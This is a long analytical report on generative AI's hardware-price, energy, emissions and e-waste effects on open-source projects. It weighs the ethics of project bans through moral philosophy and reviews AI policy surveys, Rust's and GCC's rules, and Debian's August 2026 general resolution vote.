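AI companies' share of memory purchases is easier to estimate than their effect on prices. TrendForce's forecasts imply that makers will earn about $1 trillion from DRAM and NAND in 2026. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending this year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion, according to figures Fortune reported in October. At 47%, they would spend about $350 billion on memory, or roughly a third of the makers' revenue. Some of that memory will serve ordinary computing, but other companies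 also buy memory for AI. A share of a third could make AI the main cause of the shortage, but it doesn't show how much of the price rise AI caused.

### Codeberg's drive against the market

The price of Codeberg's drive had risen from €700 to €3,700 by July 2026. Nobody can check the exact price without knowing the drive's model, but the increase can be compared with price changes across the market.

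Codeberg's claim that its drive became 5.3 times as expensive is quite believable, and so is the complaint that the drive is often out of stock. VDURA's 30-terabyte SSD became 3.6 times as expensive between the spring of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and a further rise of 48% would bring it to 5.3 times. TrendForce put the increase in server SSD contract prices at 53% to 58% in the first quarter of 2026 alone, and prices kept rising after that. Small buyers also pay more than the contract price. If Codeberg bought its drive in 2023, when flash was unusually cheap, the comparison starts from an even lower price.

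Many SSDs contain a little DRAM, which helps them keep track of where data is stored. TrendForce reported in July that a DRAM shortage was limiting the supply of small, fast server SSDs. A forge that owns three servers is likely to want this kind of drive.

Codeberg blames LLMs for the price increase, an explanation that needs more qualification than its figure does. AI is probably the main cause, but part of the extra €3,000 is likely due to the recovery from the slump, and AI data centres also run models other than LLMs. As an illustration, if the drive's price would have doubled to €1,400 anyway, AI would account for the remaining €2,300 of the increase. No one knows what flash would have cost without AI.

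### Other people in open source who pay more

Raspberry Pi makes small, cheap computers that many open-source developers use for testing, teaching and home servers. It raised prices in December 2025 and again in February 2026, and said the cause was competition from AI for memory production.

| Raspberry Pi 5 model | Before December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | $60 | $85 |
| 8 GB | $80 | $125 |
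| 16 GB | $120 | $205 |

The increase in Raspberry Pi prices depends on the amount of memory. A 16-gigabyte model became 71% more expensive, while a new 1-gigabyte version cost $45. Someone running a small web server at home can therefore avoid most of the increase, but someone compiling large programs can't. Raspberry Pi also uses an older type of low-power memory that some makers are phasing out, so AI isn't the only cause here either.

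Projects that rent servers pay for rising hardware costs indirectly, through higher rents. Hetzner, a German hosting company popular with small projects, announced price increases of around 30% for many of its servers from April 2026 because of hardware costs. A host that buys its own equipment faces a larger bill at once. GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the price of a 64-gigabyte server memory module rose from $450 to more than $900 in one quarter. Eight modules, enough for one well-equipped server, would have cost $3,600 in late 2025 and over $7,200 a few months later. These are contract prices, so a charity would probably pay more.

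The most likely effect on volunteers is a worse computer for the same money. Evertiq reports that PC brands are putting smaller SSDs into mainstream models to cut costs. This gives some support to Codeberg's worry about devices with too little storage.

AI companies pay more as well. TrendForce expects the largest cloud companies' capital spending to rise by 50% in 2027 and memory's share of it to reach 68%. On those figures, their capital spending on everything else would fall by about 9%. They can afford these prices far more easily than a volunteer association can, but they have a strong interest in cheaper memory.

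### When supply should improve

SSDs will probably get cheaper before memory does. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) reports that TrendForce's central forecast is for NAND contract prices to fall as early as the first quarter of 2027, and ordinary DRAM prices not until the first quarter of 2028. TrendForce expects global NAND supply to grow by 25% to 30% in 2027. The investment bank Goldman Sachs disagrees about the timing, and expects average prices for both to be higher in 2027 than in 2026. The two forecasts are partly compatible, because prices started 2026 much lower and so could fall during 2027 but still average more than in 2026.

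Forecasts of new DRAM capacity also differ. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in July that all three large makers were bringing new factories into operation. Rojas cites the consulting firm Deloitte, which doesn't expect meaningful new capacity until 2029 or 2030. Samsung expects the shortage to last until 2028, and Micron thinks supply will be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than it was in 2026. These companies benefit when customers believe memory will stay scarce, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. But long contracts already cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, and a new factory won't help small buyers much if other customers have already contracted for its output.

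Memory would stay expensive for some time after prices began to fall. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027 imply that DRAM prices will rise another 8% to 31% over the year. If they then fell as quickly as they did between 2021 and 2023, they would return to their 2021 level in the second half of 2031. That could happen sooner if manufacturers build too many factories, as they have before, or if AI companies suddenly cut their orders.

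### Emissions and waste from making AI hardware

Making an AI processor emits much less greenhouse gas than running it on an average grid. Nvidia estimates that manufacturing a board with eight of its H100 processors emits about 1,300 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 164 kg per processor, and attributes about 40% of this to memory. A processor that averaged 400 watts for five years would use about 17,500 kWh. At the average emissions rate for data centres' electricity, that would emit about 6.3 tonnes, nearly 40 times as much as making the processor. On Sweden's grid, the electricity would emit only about 630 kg, and manufacturing would account for about a fifth of the total.

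If each of the roughly seven million accelerators shipped in 2024 had the same manufacturing footprint as an H100, their combined footprint would be about 1.1 million tonnes. Greenpeace East Asia counted only the electricity used to make AI chips and estimated about 450,000 tonnes for that year, more than four times its estimate for 2023. Both figures are much smaller than the roughly 60 million tonnes from powering AI-focused data centres in 2025. Neither includes the rest of the server or the building that houses it.

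Tannu and Nair (2022) estimated in *The Dirty Secret of SSDs* that manufacturing flash storage emits about 0.16 kg of CO2 equivalent per gigabyte. At that rate, making one 30-terabyte SSD would emit 4.8 tonnes, as much as making 29 H100 processors. The present figure is probably lower because newer chips hold more data on the same silicon, but counting only processors may still understate the manufacturing footprint of a data centre full of SSDs.

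For now, the shortage limits the extra emissions from making memory for AI. World DRAM shipments grew by only about 4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so much of the memory that went to AI would otherwise have gone into phones, laptops and ordinary servers. Manufacturing emissions will rise more when new factories open, unless those factories run on clean electricity.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) projected in *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* that hardware for generative AI would produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste between 2020 and 2030. The world threw away 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022, according to the United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor* (2024). The high estimate for AI over the whole decade is about 8% of that one year's total.

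Wang and colleagues calculated that measures such as using servers for longer, reusing parts and recycling materials could reduce AI's waste by 16% to 86%. A small host can reuse compatible SSDs and ordinary memory modules from a retired server in its own machines, but not HBM, because manufacturers attach it permanently beside the AI processor.

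## Whether a project's refusal reduces the harm

If a project refuses AI-generated work but its contributors use the tools just as much elsewhere, the refusal saves no electricity, water or memory chips. Even contributors who obey may save little, because some projects' rules restrict only what people submit, not how much computing they use.

### What the rules forbid

SourceHut's new terms prohibit "original content written with or which facilitates the use of LLMs". The ban covers code, artwork, bug reports and emails, as well as software with generative AI features. SourceHut discourages private use of LLMs but does not ban it, so a programmer may ask an LLM questions, have it review a change or look for security holes, and then write the code by hand. Gard Spreemann's Proposal G, which did not win the Debian vote, would similarly have kept generated output out of Debian's own work but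 let developers use AI to research, analyse and criticise.

Spreemann objected mainly that people who submit generated work leave others to deal with the problems it brings. A rule about output addresses that objection well, but it is a poor way to save electricity. By Couch's factors, the small patch in the earlier worked example used about 90 Wh, and only about 10 Wh of that went on the text and code the agent wrote. The rest went on reading and storing the conversation. If the contributor asks the agent to find the fault and then fixes it by hand, the agent makes fewer calls but still has to read much of the same code, so it could easily use more than half as much electricity as before.

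Enforcement depends on honesty. SourceHut won't use detection software or go looking for hidden AI use, but it will suspend people who lie about it. It already trusts users who say they can't afford to pay. In Proposal A, Geiger called Debian's proposed ban a statement of intent and trusted developers to follow it in good faith. Proposal D describes a ban as "counter-productive and unenforceable".

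*Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* (de Fine Licht, 2025) cites studies in which people under a ban or heavy restrictions were more likely to use generative AI covertly. On this account, it is unclear whether a university that bans the tools reduces its students' water use at all. Open-source volunteers probably comply more often than students, since they have no grade to gain by cheating and many share the project's values. But a volunteer who complies with a project's ban can still use an agent all day at work.

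A forge's ban can also move AI use elsewhere. SourceHut tells projects that intend to keep using AI to leave, and suggests running their own server, joining another forge or trying GitHub, which has many features for AI users. A project that moves to GitHub might use more AI than before. The ban is more likely to save energy when a project wants to stay, because SourceHut lets projects with generated code remain if they change how they work in future.

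### From one user to a data centre

If some contributors stop using generative AI, the data centre's servers still stay on, and an idle AI server draws perhaps a fifth to a half of its maximum power. The immediate saving from each avoided prompt is therefore smaller than the average energy use per prompt, because that average includes a share of the idle power.

A project's refusal may save no electricity while computing capacity is scarce, because a company with more customers than it can serve will give the freed computing time to somebody else. Even with capacity to spare, the company might cut prices to attract new customers. In the long run, refusal saves electricity only if the company builds less capacity than it otherwise would have.

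*Against Vibes Part 2* (Bowman, 2026) argues that a boycott by users would not weaken the AI industry. William Bowman, who runs a university research lab and dislikes the industry, points out that it is supported by investors and lenders rather than by the comparatively small revenue from users. If everyone on Earth boycotted the industry, Bowman writes, "it would still have as much power as it currently has". Bowman adds that most subscriptions appear to lose money, so a boycott might even help the companies.

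This argument is convincing for one subscription but not for a worldwide boycott. Investors pay for data centres because they expect customers to pay for AI later. If the customers disappeared, companies might finish the buildings they had started but would struggle to finance the next ones. Even users who cost a company more than they pay help it persuade investors that demand is growing. Use therefore does affect construction, but loosely and slowly, and a few thousand programmers are unlikely to make a noticeable difference.

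### Sharing out the electricity for training

Theodore Ts'o argues that a company will train its model anyway, but this doesn't settle how much of the training energy to count against each user. De Fine Licht puts the energy for training GPT-4 at about 50 GWh (50 million kWh). The table divides this by different numbers of prompts and adds Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for answering each one. The two figures describe different models, so the results are only illustrative.

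| Prompts over the model's life | Training per prompt | Training and inference per prompt | Total electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50 Wh | 50.24 Wh | 50 GWh |
| 10 billion | 5 Wh | 5.24 Wh | 52 GWh |
| 100 billion | 0.5 Wh | 0.74 Wh | 74 GWh |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 Wh | 0.29 Wh | 290 GWh |

The average harm per prompt falls as people send more prompts, while the total harm rises, so the average is a bad guide to whether somebody should send another. If half the users of a popular model stopped using it, the average for the remaining users would rise, although the total would fall.

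Marginal cost has the opposite weakness. In the row for 100 billion prompts, each prompt adds 0.24 Wh, for a total of 24 GWh, but the model has used 74 GWh. Marginal cost therefore leaves out about two thirds of the electricity.

For the industry as a whole, leaving out training matters less than this example suggests. Smith and colleagues put training at 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and 20% in 2030, which would mean about 0.54 Wh of training for every watt-hour of inference in 2024 and 0.25 Wh in 2030. Including training would raise the middle estimate for a small patch from 90 Wh to about 140 Wh at the 2024 share, or 113 Wh at the 2030 share. Either increase is smaller than the uncertainty in the 90 Wh estimate.

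### How much Debian could save

If each of Debian's 1,045 developers used 1 kWh a day running an agent, on 200 days a year, they would use 209 MWh a year in total. The table replaces the 1 kWh with the daily estimates that Couch and Hausfather made from their own logs, and calculates emissions using the average for data centres' electricity, 360 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

| Use per developer per day | Electricity in a year | Carbon dioxide | Equivalent return flights |
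|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kWh (round number) | 209 MWh | 75 tonnes | about 100 |
| 1.3 kWh (Couch) | 272 MWh | 98 tonnes | about 130 |
| 3 kWh (Hausfather) | 627 MWh | 226 tonnes | about 300 |

In the article that Skeptical Science republished, Hausfather estimates that a year of heavy agent use emits about 370 kg, roughly half as much as an economy-class trip by air between San Francisco and New York. The trip therefore emits about 740 kg, or at least 1,100 kg including contrails and aviation's other warming effects. If 200 people flew that far to a conference, their direct emissions would be about 150 tonnes. All of Debian's developers together would emit less than that at Couch's rate and more at Hausfather's.

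All of these amounts are negligible compared with the industry's total. Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) roughly estimates that generative AI used 1% of American electricity in 2025, or about 40 TWh. At that rate, it would use 627 MWh in about eight minutes.

The table also greatly overstates what a Debian ban could save, because it assumes that every developer uses an agent, uses it only for Debian, and would stop completely. Suppose instead that 40% of developers use an agent for Debian on 50 days a year, and that a ban prevents half of this use. The ban would save about 14 MWh and 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide at Couch's rate, or 31 MWh and 11 tonnes at Hausfather's. These inputs are invented, and anyone who knows Debian better can replace them, but it is hard to find plausible ones that make the saving large.

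Five to 11 tonnes is as much as 7 to 15 of the return flights. Debian might therefore do as much for the climate by having a dozen people join a conference by video. (An airline doesn't cancel a flight because of one empty seat, so the saving from staying at home is uncertain in much the same way.)

Advice about how to use the tools could save nearly as much energy as a ban. Hausfather reports that small models use perhaps five to seven times less energy per token than the largest ones. If the same 40% of developers moved half their tokens to a model that used a sixth of the energy, they would save about 11 MWh at Couch's rate, compared with 14 MWh for the ban. This assumes that they all follow the advice and that the small models don't need more attempts. Running the same work on largely clean power would do much more, cutting its emissions by about 90% by Hausfather's estimate, but Debian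 can't arrange that by itself.

### Efficiency and the rebound effect

One objection to a ban is that AI's environmental impact could fall anyway as models become more efficient. De Fine Licht makes this argument, citing Google's GLaM, which had seven times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took 2.8 times less energy to train. Hausfather reports that the number of calculations an AI chip can do per unit of energy has increased about 150-fold since 2016. But AI's total electricity use has grown throughout, and Hausfather concludes that if such gains were going to reduce it, "they would have done it by now".

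Hausfather's own work with an agent shows how the rebound effect can make a saving look larger than it is. Eight weeks of that work used about 170 kWh, and would have used 950 kWh on hardware from 2020. Better chips saved less than the 780 kWh difference, because the agent would have been slower and more expensive on the older hardware, and Hausfather would probably have used it less.

Agents can also cause a rebound inside a project by making code easier to produce. SourceHut and Codeberg both complain that generated projects use too much CI. Suppose that a developer who used to write 10 patches a month produces 30 with an agent, and that each patch goes through four test runs of 75 Wh. Testing would rise from 3 kWh to 9 kWh a month, while the model would use 2.7 kWh on the middle estimate. The 20 extra patches might be well worth the added electricity, but an estimate that counted only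 the model would miss the roughly 70% of it used by tests.

A project can deal with this kind of rebound without asking who wrote the code. For example, it could run the full test suite only on patches that a maintainer has looked at, or limit how often each contributor can start it. Either measure would also save electricity on patches written by people.

### Whether a tiny contribution can be wrong

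Philosophers have argued for decades about acts that do harm only when many people do them. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) takes the most permissive view in *It's Not My Fault*. He surveys a range of moral principles and finds none that shows individuals are obliged to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions. His example is a drive in a gas-guzzling car, purely for pleasure. Global warming will be just as bad whether or not one person takes the drive. He does think individuals have a duty to press their governments to act. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) defend a similar view in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, but only for "reasonable amounts" of emissions.

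De Fine Licht applies this reasoning to institutions, arguing that even a whole university's use of generative AI has an "effectively zero" effect on climate change. If that is true of a university with thousands of students, Debian's use of generative AI has effectively no effect either.

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) explains why a small chance of making a difference can still matter. Kagan imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers have no effect on the order, but every 25th purchase triggers another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm is therefore the suffering of one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered each bird separately.

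The same reasoning can also apply to training. Suppose that an AI company needs ten million more users to justify another training run of 50 GWh. One user has a 1 in 10 million chance of triggering it, so the expected effect is 5 kWh, about four days of agent use at Couch's rate. Ts'o's calculation counts this as zero. For 1,045 developers, the expected effect would be about 5 MWh. Even if the saving is small, Kagan's argument shows that "they will train it anyway" is not a good reason to ignore training.

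The argument depends on how closely supply follows demand. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) argues against Kagan's solution, while Norcross defends it against critics who say that real supply chains are more complicated than buying meat from a butcher. AI's supply chain is certainly more complicated. Companies order chips years ahead, based on forecasts and what their investors will fund. When they are already buying every processor they can get, losing some users may shorten a waiting list without changing how many chips they order. At such times, the expected effect of refusing is probably well below the average share. It is probably closer to the average share when companies have more capacity than they can sell.

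The effect of the emissions themselves is also uncertain. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Julia Nefsky describes Mark Budolfson's objection that if a car journey pushes the atmosphere past some dangerous threshold, other people's emissions would have done so a moment later anyway. Nefsky thinks a very small chance of making a difference remains, because world emissions might peak exactly at a threshold. The damage beyond the threshold could be enormous, so a very small chance of causing it shouldn't be counted as zero harm, but nobody can calculate the expected harm from one patch with much confidence.

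Nefsky has a different complaint, that expected harm can't distinguish people who pollute constantly from people who rarely do. Ms Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies often and drives for fun every Sunday. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. One drive by each may cause the same emissions and give the same pleasure. If Lavish's drive is wrong because of its expected harm, so is Green's, which Nefsky finds much too strict. If neither is wrong, there seems to be nothing wrong with Lavish's way of life.

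Nefsky's solution is an "imperfect obligation" to keep one's emissions low enough over time, so a single drive may be fine even though a lifetime of them is not. This fits Antoine Beaupré's habit of avoiding LLMs for most work while still using one to find synonyms. It also supports Levsen's request that developers avoid LLMs "where practical" better than it supports a total ban. A project that applied this idea would consider its flights, servers, tests and AI use together. It might let a developer use an agent for a difficult bug but object to one who left five running all night.

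### Doing more because others do less

In Proposal H, Levsen argues that other people's failure to stop is a reason for Debian to do more. Budolfson argues almost the opposite in *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, imagining an asteroid that people can destroy only if everyone travels to Kansas and fires a ray gun at it. If most people clearly won't go, Budolfson thinks nobody has to spend their last days on a pointless journey, even if each person who goes delays the end of the world by a thousandth of a second.

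Budolfson's argument excuses people from cutting emissions only when they would have to give up something important, so it does not excuse wasteful emissions. It also leaves people with a duty to support effective public policies, which is similar to Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion. Whether it excuses Debian depends on what the project would lose by refusing AI. A developer who asks an agent for something that takes two minutes by hand has no excuse on these grounds, but one who can barely type without an agent because of a disability has a very good one. Hertzog, who fears that a ban would drive contributors away, could accept Budolfson's principle and still vote against a ban.

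Levsen's argument is more persuasive if other people's inaction makes each tonne of emissions more damaging. Cutting a tonne may matter more, for example, when the world is already close to a dangerous threshold. But that is a reason for Debian to do whatever cuts emissions most, and based on the figures above, a ban on LLMs may not be its best option.

### Complicity without a measurable effect

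The argument from complicity does not depend on most of these calculations. Christopher Kutz points out that the most important harms of modern life are collective and that individuals rarely make a difference to them. If people are responsible only for their own effects, nobody is responsible for such harms. Kutz proposes that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part, whatever difference they make. An AI company's engineer who helps to plan a gas-powered data centre takes part in this sense, even if a colleague would have done the same work.

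It is less clear that a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug takes part in building the gas plant. The programmer pays the company and may know about the plant, but doesn't share the aim of building it. A maintainer who accepts the finished patch is even further removed and may not have paid anyone. The case for complicity is stronger if the project officially encourages the tools, accepts free access from an AI company or appears in its advertising. A project could do none of these and still accept a patch that somebody wrote with an LLM.

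De Fine Licht objects that institutions can't apply a strict rule against complicity consistently, because they would have to give up so much else that they could hardly function. This is a good objection to an absolute rule, but it is weaker against a project that gives up the harmful things it can most easily do without, since a project can avoid one wrong without avoiding all of them. However, a project that reasons this way is again weighing harm against the difficulty of avoiding it, so it can't dismiss the size of the harm as irrelevant.

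Bowman thinks that some uses of generative AI do no harm, but that anything that gives the AI industry more power is wrong, including uncritical use and uncritical reporting of the industry's claims. By this standard, a private question to an LLM may be harmless, but a well-known project helps the companies when it announces how productive its agents have made it. This gives some support to a rule like SourceHut's, which restricts what people publish more than what they do in private.

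### Influence on other institutions

A refusal could do more good by example than through its own savings. Projects borrow each other's rules, as Servo and postmarketOS did, and Spreemann says the policies of the GCC compiler and the Rust programming language inspired Proposal G. However, SourceHut's staff had been considering limits for some time before Codeberg announced its own, so Codeberg may have affected the timing of their decision more than its content. Projects also tend to borrow from others that already share their values.

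A project's ban would help save a noticeable amount of electricity only if a great many others copied it. On the modest guess above, a ban in a project of Debian's size saves about 14 MWh a year. Saving even 0.1% of the electricity that generative AI used in the United States in 2025 would take nearly 3,000 such bans. Few open-source projects have a thousand developers, so a movement confined to open source could not save that much. It would also have to influence companies that employ programmers, or governments.

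Nefsky doubts that private restraint has this kind of influence. A friend who sees environmentally friendly products in somebody's kitchen may buy the same ones, but a government is unlikely to change its policy because one person took the train. A project's ban is more visible because it is a public statement with reasons, and journalists sometimes report it. But a statement can have the same influence without a ban, and Levsen's Proposal H was written on that basis.

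Information alone doesn't seem to change people's habits much. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports that 11.6% of participants raised environmental concerns when discussing generative AI's impact. It also cites researchers who built tools to raise awareness of that impact and found that the tools had little effect on use. A project's rule might work better than a warning, since contributors have to follow it to get their patches accepted. But nobody appears to have measured how much AI a project's contributors use before and after a ban.

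De Fine Licht sees more promise in institutions acting together. Universities are valuable customers and train many of the people AI companies want to hire, so a group of them could press for better labour and environmental standards. They could also insist on models that run efficiently in places with clean electricity. Open-source projects buy much less, but AI companies depend on their software and employ many of their contributors. Debian and other large projects could jointly demand that companies publish the energy use of their coding agents. This would take volunteers very little effort, and the figures would let projects judge whether a patch is worth the electricity used to produce it.

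## How projects have decided, and the Debian vote of August 2026

Most open-source projects that have a rule about AI permit its use, and few of those that ban it give environmental reasons. The clearest test of the climate argument came in August 2026, when Debian's developers ranked Levsen's Proposal H against seven others. A majority found Proposal H acceptable, but the developers preferred a neutral statement that does not mention the environment.

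### How many projects ban AI

Hora and colleagues classified 281 AI policies, mostly from popular GitHub projects. They found that 76% of the policies permit AI in code contributions, 7% encourage it and 15% forbid it. Policies that permit AI usually set conditions. About two thirds of all the policies require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code, and about half require disclosure of AI use. More than a quarter forbid AI in comments and code reviews, including some that allow it in code.

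Three other surveys found a slightly larger share of bans. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) studied 118 policies a few months earlier. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) combined those policies with a list that volunteers had compiled, for a total of 209 projects. Yang and colleagues sorted their 67 projects by what each one treats as the main problem.

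| Survey | Policies or projects | Ban or discourage AI | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 67 | 14 (21%) | 40 set special conditions for AI; 13 rely on their ordinary quality rules |
| Hora and Robbes | 118 | 26 (22%) | 60 welcome AI; 32 permit it |
| Robles and German | 209 | 42 (20%) | 34 allow AI if contributors understand their work; 133 permit it or are unclear |
| Hora and colleagues | 281 | 42 (15%) | 214 permit AI in code; 20 encourage it; 5 don't cover code |

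The surveys overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The results also depend on how the researchers found projects. In Robles and German's data, 36% of the projects on the volunteers' list prohibit AI, while 69% of the policies from the most popular GitHub projects allow it. People who compile such lists may notice a ban more readily than routine permission.

The earlier of the two studies by Hora and Robbes's group counted policies that merely discourage AI, such as that of the social network Mastodon, while the later one counted only those that forbid it. The fall from 22% to 15% between them therefore doesn't show that projects are dropping their bans.

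*The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, covers 86 organisations. Most of those with a formal policy permit AI. RedMonk reports that the first bans mostly came from projects that write low-level system software, such as kernels and drivers. Bans have since spread to desktop applications, such as the image editor GIMP, and to game engines.

Most projects have no AI policy. Hora and colleagues found policies in only 245 (12%) of the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub. They also cite an estimate that close to 30% of GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by early 2026. Many projects therefore probably accept AI-assisted work without a rule about it.

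### How many give environmental reasons

None of these surveys counted environmental reasons separately, and none counted complaints about hardware prices. Robles and German came closest, because they recorded the reasons that projects gave. They had an LLM classify each policy first and then checked every case by hand.

| Reason for prohibiting AI | Projects, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Burden on maintainers | 34 |
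| Quality of the code | 33 |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 |
| Contributors can't certify that they have the right to submit the code | 15 |
| Trust and culture in the community | 15 |
| Contributors don't learn | 14 |
| Ethics, including the environment | 8 |
| Security | 3 |

The ethics category combines the treatment of low-paid workers, the use of training data without consent, and the energy, water and hardware that AI consumes. So at most eight of the 42 bans (19%) cite the environment in this count. Robles and German report no environmental reasons among the 34 projects that allow AI with conditions, and found that permissive projects don't justify their position. Environmental reasons therefore appear in at most about 4% of the 209 policies.

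Projects that prohibit AI give an average of about 3.5 of these reasons each, so few would have to lift their bans if someone proved that generating a patch uses very little water.

The other surveys are less informative on this point. RedMonk rates how strongly each policy emphasises ethics, a category that combines environmental impact with consent, transparency and community values. Hora and colleagues looked at why projects revise their policies, but didn't count reasons for bans. They found 31 clearly explained revisions. The explanations are about matters such as bad patches, disclosure and human accountability, and none mentions energy, water or hardware.

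However, a written policy may not fully reflect what a project's members believe. Maintainers may leave out a reason because their colleagues disagree with it, or because they need only one good reason to adopt a rule. Rust's policy is an example.

### Rust

In February 2026 the Rust project began collecting its contributors' views on AI in a shared document. nikomatsakis summarised the responses in *Diverse perspectives on AI from Rust contributors and maintainers*, which has a section headed "AIs consume a lot of power". Many commenters worried about electricity use and its effect on climate change. tomassedovic wrote that coal plants due to close were staying open and that large technology companies were retreating from their climate commitments, and called this "absolutely unjustifiable". Clar Fon argued that the industry was expanding fossil fuel use, which is worse than slowing the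 move away from it.

Five Rust teams adopted a policy for the project's main repository that August, but for other reasons. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, who originally wrote the policy, describes three problems it addresses:

1. A polished patch no longer shows that its author made an effort or understands it.
2. Rust already had more people willing to write code than to review it, and LLMs make this worse. It had 1,281 open pull requests when Nelson wrote.
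3. Some contributors paste a reviewer's questions into an LLM and paste the answers back, which wastes the reviewer's time.

Rust's teams make decisions by consensus, which helps explain why climate isn't on this list. In a passage that Nelson quotes, the policy acknowledges that many members find AI valuable, while many others consider "its negative impact on society and the climate" so severe that no use is acceptable, and that the two groups will probably never agree. The policy is therefore based on aims that both groups share, such as developing experts and making people feel welcome. Members who oppose LLMs because of their emissions can support these rules alongside members who use an agent every day.

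The rules would save little electricity. Contributors may privately use an LLM to answer questions, analyse code or check their own work, and they don't have to disclose it. The strictest limits apply to code that an LLM originally wrote, which contributors must arrange with reviewers in advance, test thoroughly and keep out of critical parts of the compiler. These restrictions make sense as a way to protect reviewers' time, but a project trying to save electricity would have more reason to discourage long sessions with an agent, whoever wrote the final code.

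### GCC

The steering committee of GCC, a widely used collection of compilers, announced a stricter policy on 29 July. GCC's *AI Policy* rejects any "legally significant" contribution that contains LLM-generated content or derives from it. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026) explains that this means roughly 15 lines or more, the size at which copyright starts to matter under the rules for GNU software. Maintainers may accept shorter generated changes and generated test cases of any length. Contributors may still use AI for research, debugging and finding bugs if they don't include its output in their contributions.

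GCC's stated reasons are legal, and its policy does not mention energy, water or hardware. In April, a developer who had helped draft an earlier version told the GCC mailing list (2026) that AI-generated code has an unclear legal status, cannot be copyrighted and does not meet the legal requirements for contributions. Linuxiac's *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code* also presents the policy as a copyright rule. The working group that prepared the policy intended to publish a detailed justification, which it considered as important as the policy itself. But on GCC's planning page (2026), the section for the group's assessment still contains only a note to write it.

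The 15-line limit fits a concern about copyright much better than one about energy. GCC's rule allows both a one-line correction and a long test, but an agent may read a large part of the compiler to find the correction and use far more electricity than it would to write the test.

Rust's project directors had received different legal advice. nikomatsakis reports that the Rust Foundation's lawyers had no significant concerns about accepting LLM-generated code. The two projects therefore disagreed about copyright, but neither based its rules on the environment. GCC's maintainers will review their policy by the start of 2027, and clearer law could lead them to change it even if AI's electricity use keeps rising.

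### How Debian's ballot worked

A general resolution is a binding vote of all Debian developers on a statement or rule. Discussion of this one began on 23 July 2026, and voting ran from 15 to 28 August. Debian (2026) counted 425 votes, from 41% of the 1,045 developers who could vote.

Each developer could rank the eight proposals and "none of the above" from 1 to 9. A comparison page on Debian's website, produced with the help of an LLM, let developers drag the options into order to generate a ballot. They could then edit the ballot to give several options the same rank.

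Debian counts such ballots by treating every pair of options as a separate contest. For example, 244 voters ranked Proposal E above Proposal H and 154 ranked H above E, so E won that contest by 90 votes. The other 27 voters expressed no preference between the two. The count has three steps:

1. **Quorum.** At least 49 voters must rank a proposal above "none of the above". All eight proposals passed.
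2. **Majority.** More voters must rank the proposal above "none of the above" than below it. Proposal A needed more than three times as many, because it would have changed Debian's Social Contract.
3. **Winner.** If one of the remaining proposals beats each of the others in a two-way contest, it wins. Debian has a further procedure for cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but this vote didn't need it.

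In the Debian vote, a developer could rank Proposal H first and Proposal F second without weakening either against the winner. If each developer could have voted for only one option, opponents of AI would have had to divide their votes among several proposals.

### The result

Marc Haber's Proposal E beat every other option. Each proposal in the table beat all those below it, and the first figure in each pair is the number of votes for that proposal.

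| Proposal | Position | Against "none of the above" | Against E |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Neither endorse nor prohibit AI | 281–126 | – |
| B | Allow AI on conditions | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| F | Discourage AI where practical | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| D | Accept AI-assisted work, with contributors responsible | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| H | Discourage LLMs where practical, mainly because of climate | 225–176 | 154–244 |
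| G | Keep AI output out of Debian's own work | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| C | Reject LLMs as far as practical | 176–230 | 127–272 |
| A | Ban LLM contributions through the Social Contract | 144–257 | 115–287 |

Under Proposal E, AI-assisted work has to meet the same standards as any other work. Contributors must understand and review what they submit, get explicit permission before sharing confidential material with outside AI services, and discuss large automated changes beforehand. Debian encourages but doesn't require them to disclose their use of AI. The text mentions that AI can improve productivity and that copyright law is unsettled, but it doesn't mention the environment.

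Five of the eight proposals on the ballot refer to the environment in some way: A criticizes the resources used in training, B lists AI's environmental impact as a concern, C lists environmental damage, G mentions "ecological concerns", and H makes climate its main argument. D, E and F don't mention it.

Proposal B came second, which suggests that many voters didn't mind a reference to the environment in a text that allows AI. If E had not been on the ballot and everyone had ranked the other options the same way, B would have won, and Debian would have officially recognised AI's environmental impact while permitting AI-assisted contributions. But B beat F, which discourages AI without mentioning the environment, by only 178 votes to 173, so three voters could have reversed that result.

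### Support for the climate proposal

Of the 401 voters who expressed a preference between H and "none of the above", 56% chose H, which is substantial support for a text that describes the climate damage from LLMs as a deal-breaker. Some of them may have disagreed with parts of the text but preferred almost any statement to ending the vote without one. Hertzog, for example, ranked H above "none of the above" although he didn't see how raising climate change in a Debian statement would help.

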